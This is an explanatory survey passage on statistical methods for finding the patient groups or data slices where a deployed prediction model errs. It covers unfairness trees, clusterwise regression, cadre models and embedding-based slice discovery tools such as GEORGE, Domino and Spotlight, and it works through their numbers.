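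A permutation test then estimates how large a gap could arise by chance. It keeps each patient's outcome and prediction paired but shuffles the pairs among the patients, which breaks any link with age. Neher and Wolfson do this 500 times and count how often the shuffled data produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The algorithm picks the attribute with the smallest p-value, if it is below 0.05 after correcting for the number of attributes tested. It then looks for the best cut point on that attribute. Ordinary regression trees choose the attribute and cut point together, which favours attributes with many possible cut points because they have more chances to produce a good split by luck.

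Because the curves show shares, the test cannot detect an error that is proportionally the same for everyone. If actual risk is 1.1 times the predicted risk in every group, the two curves coincide and the tree makes no split. An auditor therefore has to check overall calibration separately. The test does detect a constant error of five percentage points, which doubles a risk of 5% but raises a risk of 50% by only a tenth.

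### When treatment changes the outcome

Medical risk scores cause another problem, because doctors act on them. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of dying without treatment, and the model predicts exactly that. Their doctors see the scores and give all of them a drug that halves the risk. About 15 patients die instead of 30, so the model seems to overpredict by 15 percentage points, even though it was right about the risk without treatment. If doctors treat men more often than women, the apparent error will be larger for men, and a tree may split on sex even if the model predicts untreated risk equally well for both.

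Neher and Wolfson correct for this by replacing each patient's outcome with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. The usual formula for such an estimate is

m + (1 − D) / (1 − e) × (Y − m)

Here m is the risk without treatment as predicted from the patient's attributes, D is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and e is the estimated probability of treatment. For a treated patient, the estimate is m. For an untreated patient, it is m plus the difference between the actual outcome and m, with that difference weighted more heavily if similar patients usually receive treatment. The method is called doubly robust because it works in large samples if either the model for m or the model for e is correct.

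The correction also requires that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated, and that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. The second condition often fails in ordinary care, because a doctor may decide to treat a patient based on signs of illness that the records don't capture.

### Simulations and the GUSTO-I trial

Neher and Wolfson simulated a treatment that cut the risk of the event by 90% and that doctors gave more often to high-risk patients and to members of one group. They then distorted the risk scores for two overlapping groups, with the largest distortions for people in both. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, and its second column is calculated from the size of the distortions.

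| Size of the error | Predicted risk for a person in both groups whose true risk is 30% | Runs with any split | Runs with a split on a responsible attribute | Runs that recovered the combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Small | 33% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 35% | 35.8% | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Large | 41% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 29.2% |

The false-alarm rate was 4.8%, close to the intended 5%, which suggests that the correction for treatment worked. However, treatment in the simulation depended only on recorded attributes, so the assumptions behind the correction held. When the error was large, the tree usually found a responsible attribute, but it recovered the combination of attributes in fewer than a third of runs. It was also much less sensitive when the distortion affected only people who would have the event without treatment, splitting in only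 16.6% of runs even when that distortion was large. Detection improved with more data, and fitting a tree to 100,000 patients took under four minutes.

Neher and Wolfson's real example uses GUSTO-I, an early-1990s trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. From the 30,510 patients who had received one of two drugs, they used a fifth to fit six models predicting death within 30 days. The models ranged from a regression on age and Killip class (a grading of heart failure) to a random forest with 17 predictors. Their AUCs were similar, between about 0.78 and 0.82, and their overall calibration was generally good.

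The trees still found groups in which predicted and actual deaths differed markedly. One of the fuller regression models underpredicted deaths among 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose chest pain took more than an hour to ease. It overpredicted deaths among 5,993 US patients with signs of lower risk, such as no severe heart failure. Most of the groups found across the six models involved three or more attributes. This is to be expected of a regression that mostly adds up the effects of its predictors, since it can be right about each attribute on average but wrong about combinations.

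The discrepancies were similar in a separate test set, particularly after Neher and Wolfson excluded groups of fewer than 50 patients. But the trial was a favourable setting for the treatment correction, because patients were assigned a drug at random and "untreated" meant receiving the older drug. The example therefore doesn't show how well the correction works when doctors choose the treatment.

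### Separating bias from erratic predictions

The average discrepancy can be zero in a group where the model makes large errors in both directions. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing to check for both bias and errors that cancel out. The recommended version sorts cases by an attribute and keeps a running total of how far each error lies above or below the average error. If the model is equally biased everywhere, the total stays near zero. A large departure from zero shows that the bias changes somewhere along the attribute. A second running total, of squared errors after adjustment for any bias, shows whether predictions are more erratic for some people. An automated essay marker could be right on average for non-native speakers and still grade many of them too high or too low. Debelak argues that bias may require a change to the model, while erratic predictions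 often mean that the model needs more or better data on the group.

In simulations with five attributes and no real differences, this version raised a false alarm in 2% to 5% of runs. With 500 cases and a difference in average error of 0.2 between two equal groups, it detected the difference in 93.5% of runs. SliceLine never detected it at its default setting of α = 0.6, mainly because at that setting a slice containing half the population can score above 0 only if it holds more than 83% of the total error. With α = 0.9 and no real differences, SliceLine returned a slice in 94% of runs with 100 cases and 3% of runs with 1,000 cases. SliceLine has no built-in significance test, so its false-alarm rate depends on the setting and the sample size.

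### AFISP: the worst cases first, the rules second

A tree finds groups and measures performance at the same time. AFISP, the method in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), separates the two steps. It first finds the part of the population where the model performs worst, then looks for rules that describe it.

AFISP estimates each patient's expected loss from the attributes and selects the patients with the highest estimates, so that it doesn't simply select the model's mistakes. It repeats this for subsets of different sizes and plots the model's performance in each. The auditor sets a minimum acceptable performance and takes the largest subset that falls below it.

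A rule-learning algorithm called SIRUS then searches for short rules that distinguish this subset from everyone else. SIRUS builds many trees on random samples of the data and keeps only rules that recur often enough, so the result depends less on any one tree. Finally, AFISP tests whether performance in each group is significantly below the minimum and discards groups where the difference is small. The final groups can overlap and don't cover everyone, so AFISP loses the main advantage of a tree, which puts each person in exactly one group.

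Subbaswamy and colleagues tested AFISP on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 attributes. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. They set the minimum AUC at 0.944, the AUC of a simpler model, and analysed the worst 10%. AFISP returned 13 groups. The model performed worst in a group of 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81.

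A low AUC in such a group doesn't prove that the model could do better. If nearly all the patients are seriously ill, their risks are similar and harder to rank. Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with more patients from the worst group to address this. The group's AUC rose to about that of many of the other 12 groups, so at least part of the error was reducible.

An exhaustive version of Slice Finder checked all 34,716 groups defined by one or two conditions and returned 748, including all 13 that AFISP found. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily. In a simulation with a planted failure, Slice Finder found the affected group in 94.6% of runs and AFISP in 83.4%, but AFISP was much faster when there were thousands of attributes. AFISP is therefore better for a quick first look than for an audit that must not miss anything.

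### Combinations that no single split reveals

Trees are greedy, which means each split is selected for its immediate gain, regardless of the later splits it would allow. In the earlier two-hospital example, neither sex nor hospital changes the error rate on its own, so splitting on either gives no immediate gain.

In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) consider yes-or-no attributes that are independent and evenly split. They prove that if the outcome depends only on a combination such as sex and hospital, the number of cases a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with the total number of attributes, even if the outcomes contain no noise. Averaging many greedy trees doesn't help. A tree chosen by comparing all possible trees needs far fewer cases, but the computation is generally infeasible. Pairs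 of attributes are easier to handle because an exhaustive subgroup search can check them all.

The stopping rule also matters. The unfairness tree stops as soon as no single attribute passes its test, so it would usually miss a pure combination of this kind. PASD grows a large tree before pruning, so it might split on sex or hospital by chance and then on the other. But with 50 yes-or-no attributes, five random splits have only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two, and by then about 31 of every 1,000 cases remain in the group.

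Exact cancellation is probably rare in practice. Debelak simulated an essay marker that penalised only boys writing on one topic, and the recommended version of FairTree detected the problem in every run. This case was easier because boys overall and essays on that topic overall also had lower marks. The weaker these single-attribute effects are, the more data a greedy tree needs. Tan and colleagues show that the required number of cases grows at least with the inverse square of the effect's strength, up to the exponential limit, so halving the effect can quadruple the data needed. Neher and Wolfson's simulated errors also produced single-attribute effects, but their tree still missed the combination in most runs with 1,000 patients.

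### Small changes in the data, different groups

Greedy trees are also unstable. Several splits may score almost equally well, so a few extra cases can change which one is chosen, and with it every group below. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, studied this in six medical prediction problems. Choosing trees partly for their stability improved stability by 38% on average and reduced predictive power by 4.6%. Their trees predicted medical outcomes instead of a model's errors, but the algorithm for growing them is much the same.

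Averaging many trees is the standard remedy. In 1,000 simulations by Zhang and colleagues, averaged or combined trees always estimated the deployed model's performance more accurately than a single PASD tree. But combining trees loses the single set of readable groups that was the reason for using a tree.

A tree's splits are least stable when there are no real differences between groups to find. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, study trees that look for differences in how well a treatment works, and derive similar results for ordinary regression trees. When the true effect is the same for everyone, noise determines the best split, which often falls near the edge of an attribute's range and cuts off a very small group. The estimates for such groups can stay unreliable even in huge datasets, while the tree's average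 accuracy looks good. Using separate data to choose the splits and to estimate the effects doesn't solve this. An auditor can require a minimum group size, as Zhang and colleagues did with 500 people in the lung cancer data, but the tree then can't isolate a smaller group where the model really does fail.

This is difficult partly because individual errors are a noisy target. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that groups learned from the real outcome located planted errors better than every available alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. They did worse than groups learned from the model's errors when the planted error was unrelated to the outcome.

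## Clustering cases by how well a response can be modelled

Cases can be grouped using their real outcomes instead of the deployed model's errors. Supervised clustering divides cases into groups and fits a separate model to each, choosing the groups and models together to bring the predictions as close as possible to the outcomes. Two patients belong in the same group if the same rule links their characteristics to their outcomes, even if they differ in most other ways. Unlike exceptional model mining, which picks out individual subgroups with unusual models, supervised clustering must assign every case to a group.

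An auditor can use the fitted models as a benchmark to help estimate how much of a group's error a better model could avoid.

### Fitting and reassigning

The simplest version is clusterwise linear regression, for which Späth published an algorithm in 1979. Gitman, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Novel Prediction Techniques Based on Clusterwise Linear Regression*, describe it as a search for the k groups and k regression lines that minimise

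sum over groups of [sum over the group's cases of (y − w·x − b)²]

Here x stands for a case's inputs and y for its outcome, and each group has its own w and b. The algorithm first assigns cases to groups at random. It then alternates between fitting a regression in each group and moving each case to the group whose regression predicts its outcome most closely.

Suppose x is the dose of a drug, y is the outcome, and after a few rounds the two lines are y = 2x and y = 10 − 2x. A patient with a dose of 3 and an outcome of 6 lies on the first line and misses the second by 2, so the patient joins the first group. Another patient with the same dose and an outcome of 4 joins the second group.

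Neither step can increase the total squared error, so the algorithm eventually converges, but often to a poor solution. Finding the best solution is NP-hard. Kuang and Ooi (2025), in *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression*, observe that the algorithm usually gets stuck when one line runs close to all the data and absorbs every case, leaving another group empty. The standard algorithm can do badly with as few as three groups and ten inputs, and random restarts improve the results only slowly. Their version proposes new lines whenever a group shrinks below 10% of the data. Gitman and colleagues found that different random starts often produced drastically different groups, so an auditor should not rely on a single run.

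A mixture of regressions replaces the firm assignment with probabilities. It assumes that outcomes in each group are normally distributed around that group's line, and calculates

P(group i | x, y) = share of group i × density of y around line i / (the same product summed over all groups)

If the two groups are equally large and the standard deviation is 1, the patient with a dose of 3 and an outcome of 6 has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, of belonging to the first group. The next round of fitting counts this patient mostly towards the first line and slightly towards the second. Kuang and Ooi report that a large randomised comparison of the firm and probabilistic versions found no significant difference in solution quality.

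Both versions assume straight lines and a fixed number of groups. CluBS, which Peter Zdankin, Arne Kummerow and Torben Weis published in the KDD 2026 proceedings, requires neither. Kremer (2026) explains the procedure in *Hidden Regularities in Data*. CluBS starts with a preliminary set of cases and uses symbolic regression, a search over combinations of variables, numbers and arithmetic operations, to find a formula that fits them. It then looks for other cases that fit the same formula, and repeats both steps until the formula and its group barely change. Finally, it starts again on the remaining cases.

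In Kremer's example dataset, the outcome is 2x for some cases and x² for others. At x = 3 the formulas give 6 and 9, which are easy to tell apart. At x = 2 both give 4, so a case fits both groups equally well even though its outcome is known.

### The case against clustering by similarity

Supporters of supervised clustering argue that ordinary clusters follow the largest variation in the data, which may be unrelated to the outcome. *UCSL* (Louiset, Gori and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about finding subtypes of psychiatric disorders. Brain measurements vary with age and sex among patients and healthy people alike. If this variation is larger than the variation caused by the disorder, clustering the patients is likely to separate old from young or men from women. The UCSL method first learns which directions in the data distinguish patients from healthy people, then clusters the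 patients along those directions only.

*Bayesian Supervised Causal Clustering* (Wang, Lone and Seth, 2026) shows that clusters can match the true groups well and still hide differences in treatment response. The paper simulated 1,200 patients in five groups, two of which had similar characteristics but opposite treatment effects, of 5 and −5. A mixture model that ignored outcomes matched the true groups slightly better than the paper's own method, scoring 0.77 against 0.72 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. But the average treatment effects in its clusters ranged only from −0.40 to 1.32. Merging the two groups with opposite responses would produce this result. An audit could miss a deployed model's errors in the same way if a cluster combines patients whose risk the model overestimates with similar patients whose risk it underestimates.

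Irrelevant inputs can also make clustering miss the groups that matter. *Cadre Modeling* (New, Breneman and Bennett, 2018) uses simulated data on polymers, each described by how branched it is and how easily an electric field polarises it. The softening temperature rose with polarisability among the least branched polymers and fell with it among the others. The right groups therefore depend on branching alone, but k-means used both measurements and drew the boundaries in the wrong places.

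The argument is weaker when the groups lie far apart. Kuang and Ooi note that an analyst can then solve the problem easily by clustering the inputs before fitting the regressions. Using the outcome helps most where groups with different rules overlap, which is also where the fitting is hardest.

There is little direct evidence on which approach works better. Vilsmeier and colleagues found no study in their review that compared the performance of outcome-informed and outcome-agnostic clustering. All the studies from biomedical and public health journals used outcome-agnostic clustering, while the outcome-informed methods appeared almost entirely in statistics journals. New and colleagues compared the two approaches on 262 real polymers, and their method predicted the softening temperature better than k-means with a separate model in each cluster. However, they used only one small dataset and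 were testing their own method.

### Placing a case whose outcome is unknown

Clusterwise regression uses a case's outcome to assign it to a group. This works for past cases, but a hospital deciding whether to trust the deployed model's prediction for a new patient doesn't have the outcome yet. In the dose example, the inputs give no reason to put a new patient with a dose of 3 in one group rather than the other.

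Gitman and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on about 400,000 health insurance claims, where the task was to predict the length of a hospital stay. They ran clusterwise regression on all the data, then hid the group labels of the test cases and trained a random forest to predict them from the inputs. The table shows R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The second column gives the weight on a penalty that keeps similar cases together; at very high weights the method becomes k-means. Ordinary regression without groups reached an R² of 0.30.

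| Groups | Weight on similarity | R² with the true groups | Cases placed correctly | R² using the predicted group | R² averaging the groups' predictions by probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.77 | 87% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.55 | 97% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.96 | 38% | 0.09 | 0.38 |

With two groups and no penalty, the random forest assigned 87% of cases to the correct group, but the predictions were worse than ordinary regression's. The two groups' regression lines lie far apart, so a case assigned to the wrong group gets a very wrong prediction. A heavy penalty makes the groups easy to predict but removes most of their advantage. Averaging the groups' predictions helped, but in a separate test on the same data, a random forest that predicted length of stay directly reached 0.41.

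Averaging also has a drawback that R² hides. As Kuang and Ooi point out, the average of two very different predictions may describe nobody in either group. They suggest reporting all the predictions with their probabilities, along with a measure of how clearly the inputs identify the group:

XP = 1 + (sum of p × log p over the groups) / log(number of groups)

XP is 0 when two groups are equally likely and about 0.53 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%. The recommendation for a low XP is to look for better input data instead of adjusting the model. CluBS has the same gap, and Kremer reports that its developers now want it to choose the right formula reliably when the target values are unknown.

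One solution is to base group membership on something already in the records. Gitman and colleagues required all patients from the same hospital to be in the same group, so the method sorted about 2,000 hospitals instead of individual patients. A new patient's hospital then determines that patient's group. This version reached an R² of 0.45 on the insurance data, better than the random forest and in less than a tenth of the time. This approach works only if patients at the same hospital follow similar rules.

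Cadre models, the method of New and colleagues, build the solution into the fitting. Each group, or cadre, has a centre, and the probability of membership depends only on the inputs:

P(cadre m | x) = exp(−s × distance from x to centre m) / (the same term summed over all cadres)

The constant s sets how sharp the boundaries between cadres are. The distance is a weighted sum of squared differences, and the model learns the weights along with the centres and the regressions. A penalty pushes many weights to zero, so in the polymer example, polarisability can drop out of the membership rule and still matter for predicting the temperature. To check whether a cadre is stable, New and colleagues refit the model on random resamples of the data and measure how much the new groups overlap with the original ones.

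*Data-Driven Subgroup Identification for Linear Regression* (Izzo, Liu and Zou, 2023) introduces DDGroup, which finds a region where a linear model works well. It describes the region with a readable rule that gives a range for each input, such as "age 40 to 60 and blood pressure 120 to 140". DDGroup fits a regression to the nearest neighbours of each case and keeps the neighbourhood with the smallest error. It then marks every case in the dataset whose outcome is too far from that regression's prediction. Finally, it grows a box outwards from the centre of the neighbourhood, stopping each side when it reaches a marked case.

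Izzo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, DDGroup recovers the true region if it has enough data. One condition is that outcomes are much noisier outside the region than inside it. In simulations with 1,600 cases, DDGroup scored 0.98 out of 1 for overlap with the true region. A decision tree with a regression in each leaf scored 0.28, and k-means scored 0.12. With 6,400 cases, the tree's score rose to 0.92, while k-means did not improve.

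DDGroup's gains on real data varied widely. For heart failure hospital admissions in Brazilian municipalities, a regression on the whole dataset had a test error of 0.80, and DDGroup found a box with an error of 0.04. The box held only about 6% of the data, close to the 5% minimum. Its error may be low simply because the outcome varies less inside it. For grip strength among Korean adults with osteoarthritis, the error fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

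DDGroup searches for a box of cases that a linear model fits well, rather than one where a model fails. An auditor can still use the box to find failures by comparing the deployed model with the linear model on the cases inside it. If the linear model is much more accurate there, the deployed model has failed to capture a simple rule.

### Errors that a better model could avoid

Suppose a deployed model is wrong for 30% of patients over 80 and 30% of patients transferred from other hospitals. Each group has 1,000 patients, and no patient is in both. An auditor fits a new model within each group, using the same inputs as the deployed model, and tests it on held-out data.

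| Group | Deployed model's error rate | Refitted model's error rate | Errors avoided per 1,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 80 | 30% | 28% | 20 |
| Transferred | 30% | 8% | 220 |

A search using only the deployed model's loss would score the two groups the same, but the refitted models suggest different remedies. For transferred patients, the inputs contain information that the deployed model misuses. Perhaps the first hospital has already treated these patients, so a normal blood test no longer means low risk. Retraining the model with more transferred patients, or letting it treat their blood tests differently, could remove most of the errors. For patients over 80, the hospital may need new measurements, or doctors may have to check the predictions.

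The reducible error is the deployed model's error rate minus the lowest rate any model could achieve with the same inputs. That lowest rate is unknown, but it can't be higher than the refitted model's true error rate, so the reducible error is at least 22 percentage points for transferred patients and at least 2 points for those over 80, apart from sampling error. Because these are minimums, the result for transferred patients is more conclusive. A simple model may have missed a complicated pattern among the over-80s, and a more flexible one might reach an error rate of 15%.

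The comparison is valid only if group membership depends on the inputs. Age and transfer status meet this condition, as do cadres and DDGroup's boxes. With 100 holdout patients from each group, the improvement among the over-80s would amount to two patients, too few to count as evidence given sampling error, whereas the improvement among transferred patients would amount to 22.

With supervised clustering, an auditor can find such groups without naming them in advance. The auditor would form the groups on one part of the data, fit a model to each, and compare these models with the deployed one on the rest of the data.

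Using clusterwise regression, cadre models, CluBS or DDGroup to audit a deployed AI model is so far a proposal, and there is no sign that anyone has done it. Their developers tested them on real or simulated outcomes, not on a deployed model's failures. Vilsmeier and colleagues list applications in fields such as biomedicine, finance and engineering, but none in AI auditing. Holstege and colleagues used a clustering tool on a Dutch risk-profiling algorithm, but the tool doesn't fit a model in each cluster.

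### Clusters in pure noise

Supervised clustering can produce impressive groups when there is nothing to find. Suppose every outcome is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the inputs carry no information. With two groups and a constant prediction in each, the best split puts the positive outcomes in one group and the negative ones in the other. The positive half has a mean of √(2/π), about 0.80, and its average squared value is still 1. The variance within each half is therefore

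1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36

The grouping appears to explain 64% of the variation. Four groups would reduce the remaining variance to about 0.12, and eight to about 0.03.

The improvement disappears when the outcome is unknown. The inputs don't show which group a new case belongs to, so the auditor can only guess between predictions of 0.80 and −0.80. Guessing gives an average squared error of 1 + 2/π, about 1.64, compared with 1 for predicting 0 every time.

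The same arithmetic applies to the high R² values in the insurance data. Ordinary regression left 70% of the variation unexplained. If all of this were normally distributed noise, two parallel regression lines would reduce the unexplained share to 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.25 and raise R² to 0.75. Gitman and colleagues found 0.77. Eight parallel lines would give about 0.98, and they found 0.96. Lengths of stay aren't normally distributed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that such high values are no evidence of real groups. Gitman and colleagues also warn that clusterwise regression can reach a very high R² even when the inputs and outcomes are unrelated.

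A yes-or-no outcome makes the problem worse. One group could contain everyone who died and the other everyone who survived, and a constant prediction in each would never be wrong. An auditor who compared the deployed model with these predictions would conclude that all its errors were avoidable. Using a loss of 0 or 1 as the response causes the same problem, because one group would consist of the deployed model's errors.

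A mixture of regressions offers some protection because it models the full distribution of outcomes. In the first example, a single normal distribution describes the noise perfectly, so a selection rule that penalises extra groups will usually result in one group. This protection depends on the noise having the assumed shape. If the outcomes are skewed, as lengths of stay usually are, it may take several normal distributions to describe a single group.

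Kuang and Ooi propose a warning sign, the resolvability index, which auditors can calculate from the fitted lines and the size of the errors around them. It runs from 0 for indistinguishable groups to 1 for clearly separate ones. They advise strong scepticism when the index is low, but a high value is not reassuring either, since their formula gives about 0.83 for the positive and negative halves of a single normal distribution.

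A more direct check is to shuffle the outcomes among the cases and run the method again. Shuffling breaks any link between inputs and outcomes. If the method fits the shuffled data almost as well as the real data, most of its apparent success comes from sorting cases by their outcomes.

Testing the groups on new cases can also expose false differences, if the method assigns those cases to groups by their inputs. Wang and colleagues simulated a treatment that had no effect on anyone and fitted their model with four groups. In the training data, the estimated effects ranged from −0.69 to 1.23, which would suggest that the treatment harmed some patients and helped others. In the test data, the groups' average effects ranged only from −0.14 to 0.03, and a model with a single group gave the most accurate estimates.

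## Clustering cases by similarity and ranking the clusters by error

Unsupervised slice finding avoids the false successes of clusterwise regression because it doesn't use the outcomes until it has formed the clusters. Some clusters will still have a high error rate by chance.

Supporters of clustering usually start with a more practical advantage, that it needs no table of attributes. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, point out that such tables are much less common in practice than in research benchmarks. To collect the right attributes, a developer would also have to anticipate every kind of error the model might make.

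Clustering can reveal a kind of case that nobody thought to look for. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) applied their method GEORGE to images of skin lesions that a model classified as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images with a patch from those without, and in 70% of runs it also divided the images without a patch into further clusters. In those runs, at least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. An attribute search could also have found this group, since the image archive recorded how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis, but only if somebody had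 thought to include that column.

Groups based on similarity can also stay the same when the model changes. If a developer instead compares an old and a new model on a group selected because the old model failed there, the new model will tend to look better even if it is no better in general, because some of the old model's failures were due to chance. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed groups to test changes to software built on large language models. A new version can fail the test because its performance drops on a single group, even if its average improves. However, *CASPER* forms its groups partly from the old version's successes and failures, so they still depend on the error. Clusters also stay fixed only if the embedding comes from outside the deployed model, and GEORGE's embedding usually doesn't.

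### From an embedding to a ranked list

Sohoni and colleagues developed GEORGE to retrain models to do better on the groups where they perform worst, but its first half also works as an audit. It passes each case through the model and uses as the embedding the activations of the last layer before the output, from which the model computes its prediction. GEORGE then clusters the cases in each class separately, so it never puts a benign lesion and a malignant one in the same cluster.

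An embedding often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes clustering slow and often less accurate. GEORGE first reduces the number of dimensions, usually to two, with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points and assigns each case to the cloud it most probably came from.

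The number of clusters is unknown, so GEORGE tries every number from 2 to 10 and compares the results by their silhouette score. For one case, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. A score near 0 means that the case lies on a border, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster than to its own.

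Standard clustering often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. This is a serious fault in an audit because rare groups are often the ones that fail. GEORGE therefore splits each cluster into five and keeps a piece as a new cluster if it has a better silhouette score than before and isn't too small. Simply asking for many clusters works less well. On a handwritten-digit task, the retrained model's accuracy on its worst digit was 96.3% with five clusters per class and 90.8% with 100, because the clusters broke into less meaningful fragments.

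The auditor then ranks the clusters by error, and must again weigh a group's size against how badly it is affected. PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, multiplies a cluster's error rate by its number of errors. If P and Q from the earlier table were clusters, P would score 0.16 × 320 = 51 and Q would score 0.40 × 80 = 32, so P would rank first, whereas ranking by error rate alone would put Q first.

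Finally, somebody has to work out what the members of a cluster share, usually by looking at them. Domino can suggest a description if its embedding comes from a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It averages the embeddings of the images in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the candidate phrase that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, a slice of car photographs might get the description "car". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tried this in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* on a car detector that made 155 errors on 50,000 photographs. The phrases for one slice suggested that the detector missed cars photographed from the inside, and the images confirmed it. Another slice contained images that seemed to have nothing in common.

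### The choice of embedding

Sohoni and colleagues have a good argument for using the model's own features. The model's prediction depends only on these features, so if two kinds of benign lesion had the same distribution of features, the model would perform equally well on both. If its performance differs, the features must differ too, and a larger performance gap means the two kinds are easier to separate. An embedding from another model offers no such guarantee, since it may not capture the differences that cause the deployed model's errors.

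However, the model's features may barely represent the property that would help a person understand the failure. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) describe a bird classifier that has learned to recognise land and water backgrounds instead of birds. Its features would mostly describe backgrounds, so groups formed from them would reveal little about the types of bird. They warn that a biased representation can hide an important problem from the auditor.

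Results with outside embeddings are mixed. Sohoni and colleagues studied a model that classified celebrities as blond or not and did badly on blond men, who made up only 6% of the blond faces. When GEORGE used the model's own features, it always found a cluster containing at least 88% of the blond men, but they were guaranteed to make up only 14% of that cluster. With BiT, an embedding from a network trained on a huge image collection, the cluster contained at least 68% of the blond men, and they made up at least 93% of it. BiT did worse on the other three datasets. For example, clustering handwritten digits with BiT never put the rare 8s in a cluster of their own.

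The silhouette score doesn't solve this problem. It was lower for BiT on every dataset, including the celebrity faces, where BiT was the better embedding, so an auditor who relied on the score would have chosen the wrong one there. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that outside embeddings usually beat the model's own features, but by much less when the model relied on a misleading clue, such as a chest drain. A model that relies on such a clue is likely to represent it in its features.

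### Unsupervised methods that use the error

The blond men's cluster contained so many other people partly because GEORGE didn't group the faces by similarity in the usual sense. On the celebrity and bird datasets, it replaced UMAP with a single number, which Sohoni and colleagues call the loss component. This number measures how far a case lies from the model's decision boundary, and on which side. Within one class, cases on the wrong side are errors, so clustering by this number in effect sorts cases by how wrong the model is. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a crude but effective heuristic. The cluster therefore contained the blond men and women whose faces were hard for the model to classify.

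Other well-known methods also use the error before ranking the clusters. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) calls most slice-discovery algorithms completely unsupervised, although they start from a set of cases that the model got wrong. PlaneSpot reduces the model's features to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third. Low confidence in the correct class means a high loss, so giving this dimension more weight makes the clusters depend more on the error.

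Domino controls how much the error influences the clusters by raising the probabilities of the true label and the model's prediction to the power γ. Suppose a model has missed a collapsed lung, and the X-ray could belong to either of two equally large slices. In both, 90% of patients have a collapsed lung. The model predicts "healthy" for 90% of patients in slice A and 10% in slice B. With γ = 1, the label and prediction favour A by 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 to 1.

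Now suppose that the X-ray lies exactly at the centre of B and half a standard deviation from the centre of A in each of 128 dimensions, the number to which Domino typically reduces large embeddings. The embedding then favours B by e¹⁶ to 1, or about 9 million to 1. At γ = 1, the X-ray goes to B almost regardless of the error. At γ = 10, the error's factor of 9 in favour of A becomes 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, and A is favoured overall by roughly 390 to 1. Many small differences in the embedding can thus outweigh the error unless γ is large. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added the loss to the embedding as one more dimension. This often failed to find the slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss.

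Domino used γ = 10 in its experiments and 40 for the car detector. At γ = 0, only similarity counts, while at a very large γ, each slice contains a single combination of label and prediction. For a yes-or-no classifier, these combinations are the four cells of the confusion matrix: correct positives, correct negatives, false alarms and missed cases. Domino normally fits 25 slices, so several share each cell, and the cases within a cell are divided among them by the similarity of their embeddings. Domino also starts its search from slices that each contain cases from only one cell, because starting from ordinary clusters produced slices that mixed errors with correct predictions.

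An auditor can learn little about the error rate for similar cases from a slice that contains only errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% could convince the auditor that the classifier always fails on such photographs. To learn the real rate, the auditor has to add the correctly classified cases that resemble the slice.

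A small γ can also allow false alarms and missed cases to mix in the same slice. This is a problem because Domino ranks slices by the difference between their average label and average prediction. If a slice contains as many false alarms as missed cases, the two averages are equal and the slice ranks last, however many errors it contains. A larger γ reduces this risk by separating the two types of error.

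### A region that moves towards high loss

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, doesn't divide the cases into clusters at all. It places a soft-edged ball in the embedding space, usually that of the deployed model's final layer, and moves it to where the loss is high. Each case has a weight of

max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0)

where τ sets how narrow the ball is. At τ = 0.25, a case at the centre has a weight of 1, a case at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and cases at distance 2 or more have no weight. If the case at the centre has a loss of 0.9 and the only other case in the ball has a loss of 0.5 at distance 1, the weighted average loss is (0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) / 1.75, or about 0.73. Spotlight repeatedly adjusts the centre and τ to raise this average.

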